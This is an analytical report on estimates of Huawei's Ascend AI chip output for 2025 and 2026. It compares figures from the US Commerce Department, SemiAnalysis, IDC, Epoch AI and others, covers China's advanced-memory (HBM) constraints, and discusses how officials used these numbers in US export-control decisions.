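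The 950 comes in two versions with the same logic dies. The 950DT has up to 144 GB of memory with 4 TB/s of bandwidth, and the 950PR has 128 GB with only 1.6 TB/s, half the bandwidth of the 910C. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, the stage in which a language model reads the user's prompt. The model processes many words at once during prefill, so it does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches from memory. In the next stage, decode, the model writes its answer a piece at a time and has to read its parameters from memory again for each piece, so slow memory does much more harm than in prefill.

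Splitting the work this way lets Huawei keep its scarce HBM for decode and still sell a useful chip that has none. Patel and colleagues were wrong to rule out LPDDR, though they may well have been right that it is a poor choice for an all-purpose AI chip.

Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as its own design. Epoch AI infers that it resembles LPDDR, partly because the memory in a purported photograph of the chip sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Epoch AI also notes that the 950PR was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026, when CXMT was making very little HBM but a lot of LPDDR. CXMT might instead have developed a memory between LPDDR and HBM for Huawei.

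The 950PR exists, but the 750,000 figure is a target, taken from a Tom's Hardware report of how many Huawei planned to ship in 2026. Epoch AI notes that its total of 1.5 million closely matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expected to ship, but half of Epoch AI's total is that 750,000 target, so the two figures are not fully independent.

If the estimate is roughly right, it contradicts SemiAnalysis's broader claim that Huawei could not make "even 1 million" Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Excluding every chip that depends on smuggling, the estimate is still 1.27 million, well above the 805,000 for 2025.

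The recovery is smaller than the unit count suggests. The 950PRs are half of the chips but supply less than a third of their combined memory bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that all 1.5 million chips together have as much computing power as 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, which date from 2022. A 910C has about four-fifths of an H100's computing power, so SemiAnalysis's 250,000 to 300,000 would equal 200,000 to 240,000 H100s. Epoch AI's estimate is therefore about four times as high as SemiAnalysis's in computing power, compared with five or six times in units. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) forecasts that Huawei will produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

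### CXMT's progress by late 2026

Patel and colleagues thought CXMT would probably be able to make HBM3E in 2026, and they were right. The company had begun producing it in small quantities, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*.

The quantities were still tiny in the autumn. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cites two people who said in late October that only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E was usable, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers, and one of the sources expected limited production to begin within two months. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E.

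This casts doubt on the forecast of 240,000 950DTs. Each chip has four memory stacks and 4 TB/s of bandwidth, so each stack has to deliver 1 TB/s. The HBM3 standard's limit is about 0.8 TB/s, so Huawei seems to need HBM3E or something close to it. If CXMT starts volume production only in November or December, most of that memory will go into chips finished in 2027. CXMT may have been making a suitable custom memory for Huawei earlier in the year, but the Reuters sources say Chinese chipmakers are struggling to get enough advanced memory of any kind.

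Prices also point to a shortage. Reuters reports that Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers have raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50 percent, as memory costs made it harder to expand production. HBM bought through unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price. SemiAnalysis was right that memory would be scarce in 2026, even though Huawei found a way to make hundreds of thousands of chips that don't need HBM.

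## Why the figure is four times Commerce's, and how far to trust it

The Commerce Department did not show how it reached its ceiling of 200,000 Ascends. A count made after the year ended puts Huawei's 2025 shipments at about 812,000, almost the same as SemiAnalysis's 805,000. SemiAnalysis's total is therefore probably about right, but analysts still disagree about how many of those chips were 910Cs.

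### What Commerce said

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the number first. TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China’s Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025) reports that in early June he put China's output of advanced chips at around 200,000, and the article lists both smartphone and AI chips as examples. Lutnick can't have meant to include smartphone chips, because at the die sizes, yields and capacity given earlier, SMIC could make 200,000 phone processors in about a day.

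On 12 June, Representative Bill Huizenga asked Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, whether the number was the government's formal estimate and whether it referred to Huawei's AI chips or to all Chinese ones. According to Wccftech, Kessler replied that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity" for 2025 would be "at or below 200,000", and that "most or all" of the chips would go to companies in China. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) took this to mean the number of Ascends Huawei could make. Kessler also warned against taking comfort from the figure, because China was investing heavily and catching up. The official record of the hearing is the House of Representatives' *Bureau of Industry and Security Fiscal Year 2026 Budget* (2025).

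In September Patel and colleagues called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark". They argued that by early 2026 SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its capacity. That is plausible, since 9 percent of 45,000 wafers per month has room for 3.9 million dies a year, and a 26 percent yield would give just over a million good ones. But Kessler was talking about 2025, and this argument is about SMIC's later capacity. The TSMC stockpile is a better reason to doubt the ceiling, since Huawei could use those dies regardless of how many SMIC produced.

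### Possible explanations for the gap

Epoch AI suggests that Commerce may have counted only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. John Moolenaar's House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) read the figure similarly. In its August letter to Lutnick, the committee wrote that Commerce expected Huawei to "indigenously manufacture" up to 200,000 Ascends. Commerce has not confirmed this reading, and Kessler did not say where the dies came from in his reported answer.

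Taken literally, the suggestion doesn't work. China was making almost no HBM in 2025, so the number of wholly Chinese Ascends would have been close to zero. It works much better if Commerce counted chips with SMIC dies and ignored where the memory came from. In that case:

- 200,000 910Cs need 400,000 dies, or 500,000 if 80 percent of packages work.
- At a 20 percent yield, SMIC could make 500,000 dies with 13 percent of the 7 nm capacity that CSIS reports for the start of 2025. This fits SemiAnalysis's remark that Ascend gets a fairly low share.
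- SemiAnalysis's 805,000 chips need about 1.8 million dies, so the other 1.3 million would have come from the TSMC stockpile, which was large enough.

Commerce's figure and SemiAnalysis's total could then both be right. The two organizations would still disagree about SMIC, which SemiAnalysis expected to make nearly 2.5 million Ascend dies that year.

Kessler's word "capacity" might also explain the gap, but only if it meant the capacity to make new dies. Huawei could then have exceeded 200,000 chips by using stockpiled dies, which is nearly the same explanation as Epoch AI's. If Kessler meant the capacity to make finished chips, 200,000 was an upper limit on output even with the stockpile, because stockpiled dies also need packaging.

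Commerce's figure of 200,000 would still look low if it covered only the newest model, the 910C. The lowest published estimate for that model is about 300,000. Adding the highest published estimate for the 910B, 350,000, to Commerce's figure gives 550,000, which is still far below what Huawei appears to have shipped. Kessler also spoke of "Ascend" chips in general.

The last possibility is that Commerce was wrong. The evidence comes from IDC, a market-research firm whose data Reuters reviewed. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026) gives IDC's count of about 812,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in 2025. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that more than 300,000 of them shipped in the first half of the year. By IDC's count, Huawei had passed Commerce's ceiling for the whole year within three weeks of Kessler's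 testimony.

Older chips in storage can't account for the difference. To ship 812,000 chips after making only 200,000, Huawei would have needed more than 600,000 in stock at the start of the year. SemiAnalysis puts Huawei's entire 2024 output at 507,000.

So 200,000 was much too low as a limit on finished Ascends. IDC's data can't show whether Commerce miscounted or had a reasonable estimate of Chinese-made dies and described it badly. The latter seems more likely, because the arithmetic works and Lutnick had already been vague about what the number covered.

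### How good is IDC's count?

IDC's figure of about 116,000 Cambricon cards in 2025 is close to the 117,436 units sold in Cambricon's annual report. This is reassuring, but IDC may have relied on Cambricon's disclosures, and Huawei doesn't publish sales figures that would allow the same check.

The reports of IDC's data also don't specify which Huawei chips IDC's total includes. If some are smaller models than the 910B, the number comparable with SemiAnalysis's is below 812,000. The two totals are within 1 percent of each other, but some of that agreement must be luck, because SemiAnalysis was partly forecasting and estimated production, while IDC counted shipments.

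DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.123 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2026, up 136 percent from 2025. That implies they shipped about 900,000 in 2025, while IDC counts 1.65 million. DIGITIMES expects Huawei to have more than half of the domestic market in 2026. If Huawei also had about half in 2025, it shipped roughly 450,000 chips that year. DIGITIMES may be leaving out weaker chips that IDC includes, but its lower figure is a reason not to treat IDC's as final.

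### Other estimates for 2025

| Who | When | What it covers | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | June 2025 | Ascend "production capacity" | At most 200,000 | Not given |
| Wall Street Journal, via TrendForce | By June 2025 | 910Bs and 910Cs for delivery | Over 800,000 | Press report |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | Finished 910Bs and 910Cs | 805,000 | Model of dies and memory |
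| Bernstein, via Epoch AI | 2025 | 910Bs and 910Cs | 700,000, half of each | Analyst estimate reported in the press |
| Bloomberg, via Epoch AI | 2025 | 910Cs only | About 300,000 | Press report |
| Epoch AI | After September 2025 | 910Bs and 910Cs | About 800,000 | Combination of other estimates |
| IDC, via Khaleej Times | By April 2026 | Huawei AI chips shipped | About 812,000 | Market-research data |

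The table omits the Financial Times's figure of 200,000 because it is for 910Bs in 2024, though it may look like support for Commerce. Epoch AI calls it an outlier even for that year, since other analysts estimated 400,000 to 450,000.

The Wall Street Journal's number is useful because it appeared months before SemiAnalysis published a yearly total. But it may not be independent, because the newspaper and SemiAnalysis could have spoken to the same people in the industry.

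Most of the disagreement is about the mix of models. SemiAnalysis has 653,000 910Cs, while Bernstein has 350,000 and Bloomberg about 300,000. Because of this, Bernstein's total is 13 percent below SemiAnalysis's in chips but 28 percent below in dies. IDC's count can't resolve the disagreement because the published figure isn't broken down by model.

Epoch AI chose an estimate of about 600,000 910Cs, close to SemiAnalysis's number. It says SemiAnalysis provides far more detail than the other analysts, whose estimates appear only in media reports, and knows more about semiconductors. These are sensible reasons, but Epoch AI's total of 800,000 can't confirm SemiAnalysis's 805,000 because it comes largely from the same source.

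Other work uses the same number. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* takes its Ascend figures from Epoch AI and estimates that China has access to computing power equal to 2.8 million Nvidia H100s. Huawei's chips provide about 700,000 of that, or a quarter. ChinaTalk reports that a separate estimate, based on how much computing China's AI models need, gave nearly the same total. This does little to confirm the Ascend count, because if Huawei had made half as many chips, ChinaTalk's total would fall to about 2.45 million, still well inside its range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

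### Objections to SemiAnalysis's method

Readers can't check SemiAnalysis's most important inputs. Patel and colleagues introduce the unit counts with "our data shows" and name no source. They show their SMIC forecasts only in charts for paying subscribers, and say only that SMIC's yields are lower than those of companies such as TSMC, Intel and Samsung. SemiAnalysis has ordinary reasons to withhold these details, since it sells its data and people in Huawei's supply chain would be unlikely to talk if named. Still, outsiders can test the result only against other counts, and there were few before IDC's.

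The lack of an error range is harder to defend. Ten percent of the 13 million HBM stacks is enough for about 140,000 chips, at SemiAnalysis's mix of models for 2025 and an 80 percent packaging yield. Epoch AI's assumption that Huawei got 80 percent of the stacks could easily be wrong by that much. If the 805,000 figure rested on the memory count alone, it should therefore be given as a range of something like 650,000 to 950,000.

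Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2025 chips have the computing power of 530,000 H100s, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure lies between 450,000 and 620,000. That range looks too narrow, because Bernstein's mix of chips, converted at the same rates, comes to about 390,000. Epoch AI cites Bernstein's estimate but gives it very little weight.

SemiAnalysis's loose wording about dies and chips has probably misled other writers, but it doesn't make the 805,000 wrong, because the figure for finished chips is clear and roughly matches the supply of parts.

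SemiAnalysis also wants tighter export controls. In its September report, it calls for action against CXMT and its packaging partners, closer work with South Korea and more effort to catch HBM smugglers. Patel and colleagues say their disclosures helped to stop one smuggling route. A high figure for 2025 followed by a collapse in 2026 suits the case for tighter controls, because it suggests both how much harm loopholes do and that controls work. But people who favour strict controls don't all prefer high numbers; Moolenaar relied on Commerce's low one. SemiAnalysis also sells forecasts to investors, who would presumably stop paying if it slanted them too far.

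SemiAnalysis gives enough detail for outsiders to find its mistakes, unlike a newspaper report that gives only a total. Teardowns confirm that Huawei used foreign dies and memory, and company filings support part of the smuggling story, but neither shows how many chips Huawei finished. IDC's count is the best support for SemiAnalysis's total. Nothing comparable supports the figure of 653,000 910Cs, so it deserves less trust.

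### How officials used the numbers

People have used both low and high estimates to argue about which Nvidia chips the US should sell to China. In July 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) cited Kessler's figure of 200,000 in a letter opposing sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. Moolenaar argued that Huawei made too few chips to replace H20s, so blocking them would leave Chinese companies with less computing power.

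By December, officials were using a much higher number. On the 8th the Trump administration announced plans to allow sales of the H200, which is far more powerful than the H20. Bloomberg reported the next day that officials had considered estimates that Huawei's capacity to make 910Cs would rise to "a few million" in 2026. It said they had also concluded that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72. The House Select Committee on China quoted the report in a letter to Lutnick, said that CloudMatrix needed more than five times as many chips to match the NVL72, and asked for a briefing on the evidence by 15 January 2026.

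"A few million" is at least ten times Kessler's ceiling for the year before. It resembles SemiAnalysis's estimate that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited memory. If Huawei had only Chinese memory, SemiAnalysis expected it to make 250,000 to 300,000. Officials may therefore have taken an estimate of logic-die capacity and assumed Huawei could turn all the dies into finished chips, but they have not published their analysis.

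Huawei's shipments so far don't support the officials' number. TechNode reports that IDC put them at 572,000 for the first half of 2026, nearly double the same period of 2025 but well short of a few million a year. The half-year figure is also about twice SemiAnalysis's forecast for the full year, although that forecast covered only 910Cs and assumed no new foreign memory. The H200 sales went ahead, and Legis1 reports that the first official confirmation that shipments to China had begun came at a July 2026 hearing with Kessler.

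Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, argued that the H200 decision was a mistake even if Huawei made far more chips than he expected. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, he multiplies the number of chips Huawei and Nvidia each make by the chips' processing power. In his high scenario, Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Its output of computing power would then be about 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, falling to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027 because Nvidia is both improving its chips and making more of them.

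The 2025 result of 5 percent is reasonable. McGuire assumes that Nvidia made 4.5 million chips, so Huawei's 800,000 is 18 percent as many. Nvidia's best chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's, which would give Huawei 3.6 percent of Nvidia's computing power. The percentage should be somewhat higher because Nvidia also sold older, weaker chips that year. On McGuire's assumptions, even 3 million Huawei chips in 2026 would raise it only to about 6 percent. The officials' estimate was therefore a weak reason to think that Huawei was about to rival Nvidia, whether or not it was correct.

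McGuire appears to misreport SemiAnalysis. He writes that it expected Huawei to finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips in 2025, despite having up to 1.5 million dies. The September report gives 805,000 for 2025, and its range of 250,000 to 300,000 is for 2026. The 1.5 million figure is also for chips, not dies. McGuire probably put the 2026 forecast in the wrong year, unless he was citing another SemiAnalysis estimate.

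This may be why he calls 800,000 chips "double the highest public estimates", although both SemiAnalysis and the Wall Street Journal had already published figures that high. The mistake doesn't affect his argument, because he calculated Huawei's share at 800,000 anyway. IDC's later count roughly matched the number of chips in the 2025 scenario he considered very aggressive, though some of the chips IDC counted were probably 910Bs rather than the 910Cs he assumed.
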